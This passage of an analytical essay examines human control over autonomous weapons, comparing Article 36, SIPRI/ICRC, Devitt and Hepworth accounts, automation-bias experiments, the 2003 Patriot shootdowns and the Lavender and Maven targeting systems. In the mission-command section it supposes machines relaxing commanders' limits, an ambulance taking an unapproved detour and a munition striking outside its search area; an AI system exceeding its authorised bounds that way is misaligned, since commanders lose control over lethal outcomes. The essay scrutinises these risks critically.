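A munition that homes only on radar emissions cannot detect a clinic. Without a radio link, it can break off an attack near the clinic only if someone entered the clinic's position before launch, which amounts to the ICRC's circle. Sari's account is more permissive than the ICRC's about who or what may verify a target, but in this case it seems to require at least as much of the commander.

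Article 57 poses a difficulty for the idea that proportionality applies only after activation, because it also requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. Planners can form that expectation without knowing exactly which target the weapon will select, just as a commander can expect a mined road to be dangerous without knowing who will drive along it. Sari could answer that releasing the munitions does not yet launch an attack, which leads back to the dispute over when an attack begins. It seems better to require both a forecast before launch and a second assessment when the munition has found a possible target. A fire-and-forget munition would then be acceptable only where the forecast is sufficient without the second assessment.

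The case is harder if the clinic was not there at activation, for example because a medical team put up its tents 40 minutes after the launch. The ICRC would ask whether this was reasonably foreseeable, and a new aid post is hardly surprising when there is fighting close to a populated area. Under the view that stresses reliance, the commander has probably not broken the law, as long as the original assessment was careful. Sari would still require one of the three arrangements, but a map from before the launch would no longer help.

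A one-hour time limit would have prevented this strike, since the radar arrived after 70 minutes. But it could as easily have arrived after 45, when the tents were already standing and the munitions would still have been searching. Then only up-to-date information about the tents, and a way to act on it, could have protected the people inside.

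## What human control over an attack requires

An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, yet few people would say that nobody controls where it lands. A definition of human control that required current information about the target, and the power to act on it until the moment of the strike, would exclude many ordinary weapons like this one. A useful definition has to explain what control the crew still has after firing, and whether a commander still has it after releasing twelve autonomous munitions to operate for two hours.

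Governments mostly agree that people must keep some control over attacks, but the terms for it vary. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the experts in Geneva prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Many others in the debate use an older phrase, "meaningful human control".

### What "meaningful" adds

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. It started from two situations that it expected nearly everyone to reject. In the first, a machine applies force with no human control. In the second, which the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is going on.

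In its early papers, Article 36 said that the people behind an attack need enough information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for choosing the target. It also said that a person must start the attack with a deliberate act, and that the people behind the attack must answer for the result. By 2016 it had added that the technology should be predictable and reliable, and that people should have a chance to intervene in time. It largely left governments to decide how much of each is enough.

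In 2015, the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon and the army has trained the operators well enough for them to control it effectively.

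Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. They worried that a strict definition of human control would condemn weapons that nobody objects to, because people have attacked places they could not see in real time ever since the catapult. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands constant observation, but a weaker defence of autonomous weapons, because a catapult crew aims at a particular place.

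The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in 2018. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. For a system of people and machines, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking**: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
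- **Tracing**: for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understood what it could do and recognised their own responsibility for it.

Suppose a commander would not want to destroy a radar beside an aid post. If medics set up an aid post beside the radar after launch and the munition strikes anyway, its behaviour has not tracked that reason, even if every sensor worked perfectly. Tracking would have succeeded if the munition had broken off by itself, if a supervisor had stopped it, or if the commander had excluded the location beforehand. On this account it does not matter who or what responds, so very different arrangements can be compared. But the account leaves open whose reasons count. A weapon could track the wishes of a commander who wants to terrorise a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that those are not the relevant moral reasons,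 but someone would still have to specify which reasons are relevant.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, are more practical. They wrote for SIPRI and the ICRC after a joint workshop in Stockholm, and they set a requirement with two parts. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. Three kinds of control measure serve these aims:

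- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as target types, area, duration, the munition's effects and a fail-safe that switches it off
- controls on the environment, such as exclusion zones, barriers and warnings
- controls through human–machine interaction, meaning that people supervise the weapon and can veto a strike or deactivate the weapon

Workshop participants disagreed about whether better technology could one day make up for less human control, but both sides expected users to apply all three kinds of measure. They worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that probably no single combination of measures suits every situation. When one kind of measure is weak, the others have to be stricter.

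Someone can support one part of the requirement without the other, because the two reflect different ethical concerns. People who care mainly about results want certainty about effects, and might give up the human decision if a machine harmed fewer civilians. Others would object even then, because they think killing requires a human decision. Boulanin and colleagues note that the strictest version of this second view requires a person to reason about every use of force. That would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps against purely military targets with nobody inside, such as incoming missiles.

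### Command instead of control

People cannot follow an operation that runs much faster than they think, and their attention fades during one that runs very slowly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people make the decisions beforehand. A commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones, so that they could consider each decision at a human pace.

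The commander would then sign an "advance control directive", which authorises what the machine may do while nobody can intervene. It would describe the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also specify what the machine must record for later review.

Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients can state in advance which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt concedes that a wealth of evidence shows these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not reconsider its agreed task.

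This solves only part of the problem. If plans fail because circumstances change, a munition that rigidly follows its plan makes the failure worse. The two cases also differ morally, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, whereas the people living near a radar have not agreed to anything.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to machines. They argue that meaningful human control, as they define it, depends on a continuous link that an enemy can attack, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes armies want autonomous systems.

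Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander finds out partway through and approves. They present this as mission command working as it should.

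Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act within certified bounds, but the ambulance in their example may relax a limit for the sake of its mission. That is probably justified for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier. But suppose a munition finds a radar just outside its search area, cannot reach the commander, and strikes because its mission was to destroy radars. A commander can approve a detour after it has begun, but an explosion is over too quickly for that. When there is no link, a commander cannot safely rely on a limit that the machine may relax.

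### Does this lower the standard?

In a 2025 statement to the government experts, Human Rights Watch rejected the idea behind meaningful human command, without mentioning the term. It said that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, "not long before", because whoever uses the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly. It accepted that absolute control is unnecessary, and said that the value of limits set in advance depends on how far ahead people set them. Boulanin and colleagues similarly hold that decisions made earlier, for example during design or mission planning, cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

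In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that deciding early leaves more time for moral deliberation, while deciding late makes better information available. They would typically decide as much as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

By that measure, Devitt's directive could raise the standard of preparation, since rehearsing an attack at a human pace with a lawyer in the room is better preparation than reading the manual. But it would lower the standard if a directive signed in March replaced an assessment on the day of an attack in June. The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues is harder to defend when applied to weapons. They say their approach shapes the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences instead of trying to predict what it will do.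 A commander who cannot predict the weapon will struggle to have reasonable certainty about its effects.

### Six ingredients and four cases

Together, these accounts suggest six elements of control: knowledge of the weapon, knowledge of the situation, time to judge, authority to refuse, power to intervene, and responsibility afterwards. Four cases help show which of these elements are not necessary for control.

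| Ingredient | Artillery shell | Approval by reflex | Well-understood weapon in an empty sea | Adaptive weapon with a stop button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the situation | Yes, from an observer | Too little about the target | Yes | Perhaps |
| Time to judge | Before firing | Too little, or unused | Before launch | Before launch, but often too little later |
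| Authority to refuse | Yes | Perhaps only on paper | Yes | Yes |
| Power to intervene | None after firing | On paper | None after launch | Yes |
| Responsibility afterwards | Yes | Yes, perhaps unfairly | Yes | Yes, perhaps unfairly |

### A shell that nobody can recall

An observer reports enemy guns in a wood, and a crew 20 km away fires at them. Nobody can stop or redirect the shell during its flight of about a minute. The attack still seems under control, because people have chosen the target, the place and the time, and little is likely to change in a minute. Boulanin and colleagues take much the same view of what counts as control, although they accept that users of ordinary weapons may also be unsure of the consequences in the confusion of war.

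So a person can control an attack without being able to intervene in it, which conflicts with many definitions of meaningful human control. According to Hepworth and colleagues, who draw on two earlier reviews, these definitions commonly include an effective means of intervention, training and information, reliable technology, and accountability. Proponents of these definitions may be thinking of weapons that operate for longer.

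Control over an attack requires knowledge of the situation. Without the observer, the crew might fire at a three-day-old map reference. It would still control where the shell lands, but not what the attack does, because the guns may have left and a family may be sheltering in the wood. Knowledge of the weapon is just as necessary. A crew that does not know whether its shells land within 100 m of the aiming point or within 2 km is not really choosing what to hit.

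Human control is necessary for an attack to be lawful, but it is not sufficient, because the law also requires people to use that control to protect civilians. A crew that deliberately shells a crowded market breaks the law even if it has excellent control over the attack.

### Approval by reflex

An operator with every formal power can still have no control if they approve each target a machine nominates almost without looking. Boulanin and colleagues borrow a four-step scale from the researcher Daniele Amoroso and others. People may consider and choose each target themselves, choose from a list the machine provides, approve a target the machine has selected, or only be able to veto. Boulanin and colleagues write that if people only rubber-stamp the machine's lists or selections, such weapons could be autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

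An operator may approve targets by reflex for several reasons. The operator may have only five seconds for each decision. Devitt argues that training can speed up rules of thumb to some extent, but that nobody can speed up careful deliberation. The screen may show a location and a confidence score but no picture. A superior may demand a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals. Or the operator may have stopped checking because the previous 200 nominations were correct, which is a form of automation bias.

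Giving the operator more time would help if the operator is rushed, but not if the pressure to approve comes from a superior. In either case, the approval hardly depends on what is on the screen. The idea of tracking suggests testing this by showing the operator a school bus instead of a radar during an exercise. If the operator approves the bus too, the approval button adds nothing to human control.

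Human control seems to require time to judge, but that time can come before the attack. A commander preparing a ship's missile defences may have hours to decide when to switch them on and what they may shoot at, even though nobody can deliberate once the missiles arrive.

Someone other than the operator, such as a commander, may also have control. A commander who expects operators to approve targets by reflex can assess the weapon as if it had no operator and set limits accordingly. The commander then has as much control as those limits provide. The danger is that the commander relies on the operator to catch mistakes while the operator assumes the commander has already vetted the targets.

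A gunner who is not allowed to refuse an order does not control the attack, but the officer who gave the order may. Human control is lost only if nobody has both the authority to refuse and the knowledge needed to use that authority. The officer's authority must also be genuine. In Devitt's view, commanders are not morally responsible for what follows if they decide under coercion or on partial information that someone selected to serve an agenda.

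### A well-understood weapon in an empty sea

In the earlier example, only enemy warships in the stretch of sea match the target profile. A commander launches a weapon there that has no radio link. Tests have covered the conditions it will meet, and there is good reason to believe that no other ships will enter the area for six hours.

People seem able to keep control over an attack even when nobody can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if the weapon attacks objects and other controls make it certain enough that protected people and objects are not at risk. They think people need to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings.

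The commander has decided to sink any enemy warship in the area, but nobody has decided to kill the crew of this particular ship. Those who want a human decision about every use of force could object to that. The objection seems fairly weak at the moment of launch, since a gunner who shells a trench does not know which soldiers are in it either. It becomes stronger as time passes. If the governments agree to a ceasefire in the fourth hour, the commander no longer has a reason to sink anything, but the weapon goes on searching, so tracking fails even though the sea is as empty as before.

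Human Rights Watch bases a more practical objection on the history of cluster munitions. Their defenders often argued that they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This history is a good reason to doubt that armies will use autonomous weapons only in empty places, but it does not show that the commander at sea lacks control.

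Human control depends on the weapon's instructions as well as its setting. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it at a target. A naval mine that waits for a certain acoustic signature has a less precise description of its target. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has more room for interpretation. They see no sharp boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one. Still, the mine only has to match a signature, while classifying something as a threat can involve guessing at intentions. If the weapon in the empty sea had the unmanned vessel's orders, the commander would know much less about why it might strike.

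### A weapon that its user can stop but not predict

Some proposed weapons would use machine learning to change how they select targets after activation. Boulanin and colleagues report that critics call these weapons "unpredictable by design". Suppose a user watches such a weapon through a camera and can stop it at any time. Unlike the artillery crew, this user can intervene, yet the user seems to have less control over the attack than the crew does.

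Stopping a weapon helps only if the user recognises a mistake before the strike. A munition that dives from 1,000 metres at 100 metres per second reaches the ground in ten seconds. In that time the user has to notice the dive, work out what the munition is aiming at, decide that the target is wrong and send the signal to stop. The signal can be delayed by anything from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues. Human Rights Watch says that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it.

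The user would have far more control if the munition needed approval before every dive. Nobody could predict which object it would select, but that would matter less as long as the user could see the object properly and had time to judge it. Knowing how the weapon selects targets is therefore most important when the weapon will strike unless somebody stops it.

Limits can also compensate for some unpredictability. If the commander used the adaptive weapon in the empty sea, with limited fuel and a timer, neither of which its software could override, it could do little harm to civilians. The commander would still have to know that the fuel and the timer limit the weapon whatever its software learns. A commander therefore always needs some knowledge of the weapon, but it may be enough to understand a timer rather than a neural network. These limits bound the harm from the attack but do not give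 the commander control over what the weapon does within them.

### Control and blame

Being held responsible for an attack afterwards does not seem to be part of controlling it, since a dictator whom no court will ever try can have complete control over an attack. Responsibility still matters, because armies that never have to answer for their attacks have less incentive to preserve what control does require.

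Blame can also fall on someone who had no control. Devitt cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that someone can become an easy scapegoat when a machine unexpectedly hands them a decision they lack the time or information to make.

Hepworth and colleagues answer worries about a responsibility gap by pointing out that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. But a signature in that chain does not prove that the signatory understood what the weapon could do, as tracing requires. They would also place accountability with the military unit as a whole. This reflects how armies work, since many people contribute to one attack, but it makes it easier for each to assume that somebody else has understood the weapon.

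### When limits can replace intervention

Intervention lets people respond to things they did not know or could not foresee at launch. A commander can do without it if, within the limits set on the weapon, a situation in which they would want to stop a strike is unlikely to arise. Tighter limits rule out some of these situations. For example, a shorter search leaves less time for medics to put up tents, and a smaller search area may exclude the field where they would put them.

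This substitution fails when the commander's reason to stop is unrelated to target type, place, time or number. A warship that has surrendered may still be of the specified type, in the permitted area and within the time limit. A shorter time limit makes a surrender during the search less likely, but if the crew does surrender, only someone who can see it and stop the weapon can respond.

It also fails when the limits depend on an operator who may be unable to intervene. A commander may allow a larger area because an operator is watching, but the enemy may then jam the link. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for this and rely more on other controls, such as restrictions on targets and a fail-safe. The rule suggested earlier, which ends a supervised search soon after the link fails, would serve the same purpose.

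The artillery shell offers a rough standard for how tight the limits have to be. The relevant measure is the time between the last moment when a person can change the outcome and the strike. Under the earlier model of how fast an assessment ages, a shell that flies for one minute towards the village on a main road has about a 1.7% chance of landing after a relevant change. The table uses the same invented rates of change to show how long a weapon without a link could search before a strike carried the same risk.

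| Setting | One relevant change every | Search time with the same risk as the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Village on a main road | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Thinly populated countryside | 6 hours | 6 minutes |
| Open sea | 10 days | 4 hours |

The two-hour search in the earlier example would meet this standard at sea but not on land. A larger search area can shorten the permitted time further, because the ICRC wants the commander to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, so a change in any village matters. If the area contains ten such villages and they change independently, the permitted time falls from one minute to six seconds. Excluding the villages from the search would be more practical.

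The standard is crude, because artillery fire on a village can itself be unlawful and the calculation covers only changes after launch, not mistakes about what was there before. But it helps to compare limits on an attack with intervention by an operator. Over two hours in the single village, the chance of a relevant change is about 86%. An operator who noticed 90% of such changes and stopped the strike in time would reduce the risk to about 9%, still five times that of the shell. To match the shell, the operator would have to notice about 98% of them and stop the strike in time.

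## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Noticing 98% of the relevant changes would be hard in any job, and it is harder for someone who watches or approves a machine's choices, because the machine has already given an answer and is usually right. Experiments, accidents and wartime reports give some idea of how often people catch its mistakes.

### Why agreement becomes the default

An officer reviewing targets nominated by software might see little more than a label such as "air-defence radar" and a small picture. The officer can agree with one click but has to find other evidence to disagree. The software may have used intercepted signals or earlier images that the officer never sees, so if the picture looks wrong, the software may have made a mistake or may have better data.

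*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a crane that the software has labelled a radar. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Commission errors are the main danger when a person has to approve the machine's proposals, and omission errors matter more when a person supervises the machine as it acts.

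People are also worse at noticing things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. No machine was advising them, so they missed the tools through a failure of attention rather than misplaced trust in a machine.

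A machine with a good track record makes both problems worse, because its mistakes are rare and people have good reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Time pressure adds to this, since an officer with 20 seconds can read the machine's answer but has little time to look for evidence against it.

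### A reviewer and 100 nominations

Suppose a machine nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones. On average, that removes 3 wrong nominations and 4.5 right ones, so 7 of the 92.5 approved targets are wrong, or 7.6%. The review reduces the share of wrong targets by only about a quarter. To lower that share to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 91% of the wrong nominations.

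The next table keeps the same reviewer but changes how often the machine is wrong.

| Wrong nominations per 100 | Wrong among those approved | Share of rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 72% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 6% |

With the best machine, 94% of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. A reviewer who learns this will sensibly start to reject less, and will then catch even fewer of the remaining wrong nominations. So a diligent reviewer can come to agree by default. This may be the right policy on average, but it makes the review nearly worthless for the people whom the remaining wrong nominations would kill.

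The rates of 30% and 5% are invented. Experiments can show whether they are plausible.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft with some features hidden, for 7 or 10 seconds each. Most then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions called the adviser either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described it as either extensively tested or still being tested.

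People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. Participants who got every practice aircraft right also changed their answer less often after AI advice, 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

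However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Even with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow software that has passed extensive tests. The experiment is therefore a better measure of willingness to rely on advice than of automation bias, and it provides little evidence about trained operators.

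Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap.

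The same data suggest a higher error rate if we count only the cases where the participant's first answer was right. Sometimes the wrong advice matched a participant's own mistake, so there was no right answer to overturn. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the civilians'.

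The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to 524, the number of easier rounds in which the design would have them receive any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. Many of these "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

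Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training explains the cadets' better results. The civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets' conditions also differed from those of operators in combat. They formed their own view before seeing the AI's advice, the whole survey took about 12 minutes, and the AI had no long record of being right. These conditions probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be for a reviewer at the end of a night shift.

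### A robot that disagrees at random

Participants did much worse in an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

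When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers at random, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some ability to tell when they had been wrong. But those who reversed were no more confident afterwards than before, which suggests that they followed the robot while still unsure whether it was right.

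Some of this was reasonable, because the participants did not know that the robot's answers were random and got no feedback that could have shown them. If they thought the robot was right 80% of the time, following it would have been sensible. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model real military identification procedures. The experiment is most relevant to reviewers who cannot check a nomination and never find out whether a past strike hit the right person.

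Real operators are also often tired. In the experiment reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing in undersea threat detection*, automatic cues did not improve alert participants' detection of threats. Fatigue did not reduce detection with the cues, but it made participants more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion when one is needed.

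### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew can authorise each launch or use automatic mode, in which Patriot is an autonomous weapon that fires by itself while the crew supervises.

On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

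The British inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, identified several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, covering many missiles found around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of who else was in the air. The crew had completed their training, but it concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

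On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a commander ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired without anyone making a further decision.

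In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more control by operators, with changes to the software, displays and training. The board also pointed out that some 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot batteries had created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare error would kill someone. Of the 11 targets Patriot is known to have fired at, nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

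Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. This explanation seems fairer than blaming automation bias alone. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but with one minute to decide and no other view of the airspace, it had little basis for refusing. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 may not have realised it still had a decision to make.

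### Lavender and Maven

Systems that only suggest targets have attracted more attention in recent wars. They are not autonomous weapons, but they show how human approval might work under pressure.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed intelligence officers, the report's main sources, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each marked person before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. The army had allegedly checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10% were wrong, and accepted that error rate.

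The army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who cite later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the account of decisions within seconds was likely incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

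If the officers' account is right, the review did almost nothing about the most important mistake, because checking that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there wrongly, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the review. If commanders instead chose to accept a known error rate, more attentive reviewers would not have solved the problem. Both accounts could be partly true. The officers were anonymous and the army has not published its approval records, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical review took.

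In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report from March 2026, write that Maven got information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, about 20 people using Maven in an American corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

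These figures cover speed and staffing, but not how many of Maven's recommendations were wrong or how often people rejected them. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 may remove tedious work such as copying coordinates, but it may also remove people who would have noticed that a building was a school. Without the rejection rate and an independent count of errors, no one can tell which effect was larger.

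### Measuring a person's contribution

The Israeli engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. It is zero if the outcome is certain and one bit if it is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object and Z the outcome, attacked or not. The human share is then

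H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when one knows the machine's classification. The human share is zero if the machine's output always predicts the outcome, and 100% if it does not help to predict the outcome at all.

Suppose the machine in the earlier example examined 1,000 objects to produce its 100 nominations, and nobody looks at the other 900. The reviewer approves 92.5 of the nominations. H(Z) is then about 0.445 bits and H(Z|Y) about 0.038, so the reviewer's share is about 9%. The table compares this share with those of other reviewers.

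| Reviewer | Human share |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% |
| Rejects 30% of wrong and 5% of right nominations | 9% |
| Rejects exactly the 10 wrong nominations | 11% |
| Tosses a coin for each nomination | 35% |

The measure therefore captures how much a reviewer influences decisions, not how good the reviewer's judgement is. A high score does not show that anyone is exercising judgement, since a reviewer who tosses a coin scores far above a perfect one. A score near zero is still a useful warning that the approval step is changing almost nothing.

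Douer and Meyer model a weapon and assume a rational operator who combines their own observations with the machine's classification. The human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and approaches zero when the machine is three times as good. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad it is to hit the wrong object, because the operator then has a reason to follow the machine less.

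The model gives the same share for approval and for supervision, since the person can override the machine in both. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they leave out time. Their result assumes that the operator always decides before the strike, and the F/A-18 case shows why that assumption matters.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model of how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine's help. Sixty students had to spot defective factory items by the length of a rectangle, helped by a red or green light. Most groups contributed fairly close to the share the model predicted. But students with a hard version of the task and an accurate light contributed 46% when they should have contributed 12%, and they did worse than if they had just followed the light. These students trusted the machine too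 little, the opposite of automation bias.

To investigate a single event, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask how much of the information behind the decision came from the person instead of the machine and, separately, how reasonable the decision was given everything the person knew. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably contributed little of the information, because nearly everything they knew came from Patriot. Their decision could still have been highly reasonable if they had good reason to think a missile was about to hit them. That combination suggests changing the system before punishing the crew.

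### What might help

The West Point results on training are encouraging, but the Patriot crews were trained too, and their training had taught them, among other things, to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none. If that pattern holds, a short course on AI could backfire. Crews probably need practice with the errors their own system makes, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile.

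Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance in its face-matching experiments fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence from other studies that deciding first reduces overreliance. Deciding first cannot be enough by itself, because the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study also did so and still gave in to the robot more than half the time. They could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory, whereas the cadets could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft.

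Independent information therefore seems more important than the order of the steps. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew. In the nomination example, a second sensor or a recent report from someone on the ground would let the reviewer detect what the software could not. A second officer looking at the same label and small picture would add much less. If two reviewers each caught 30% of the mistakes independently, they would catch 51% together, but if the same picture misled both, the second would catch nothing new.

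Displays can also show how uncertain the machine is, though the evidence that this helps is indirect. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. These descriptions applied to the adviser in general, whereas a display could score each target. Even then, a score would not warn the operator when the software is confidently wrong. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow.

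Armies could also plant errors among the real nominations, as airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage. This makes mistakes less rare, which should help with the attention problem that Wolfe found, and it lets armies measure directly what share of mistakes reviewers catch. They could learn a lot from only ten planted errors. A reviewer who catches 30% of mistakes would catch eight or more of the ten only about once in 600 tests, while one who catches 90% would do so 93% of the time.

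No published trial seems to have used planted errors to test reviewers in military targeting. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would only learn to spot the fakes. The software would also have to reliably remove any that reviewers approved, so that nobody fires at one. That is manageable for a system that only nominates targets, but for a supervised weapon that fires by itself, such tests should be run in a simulator.

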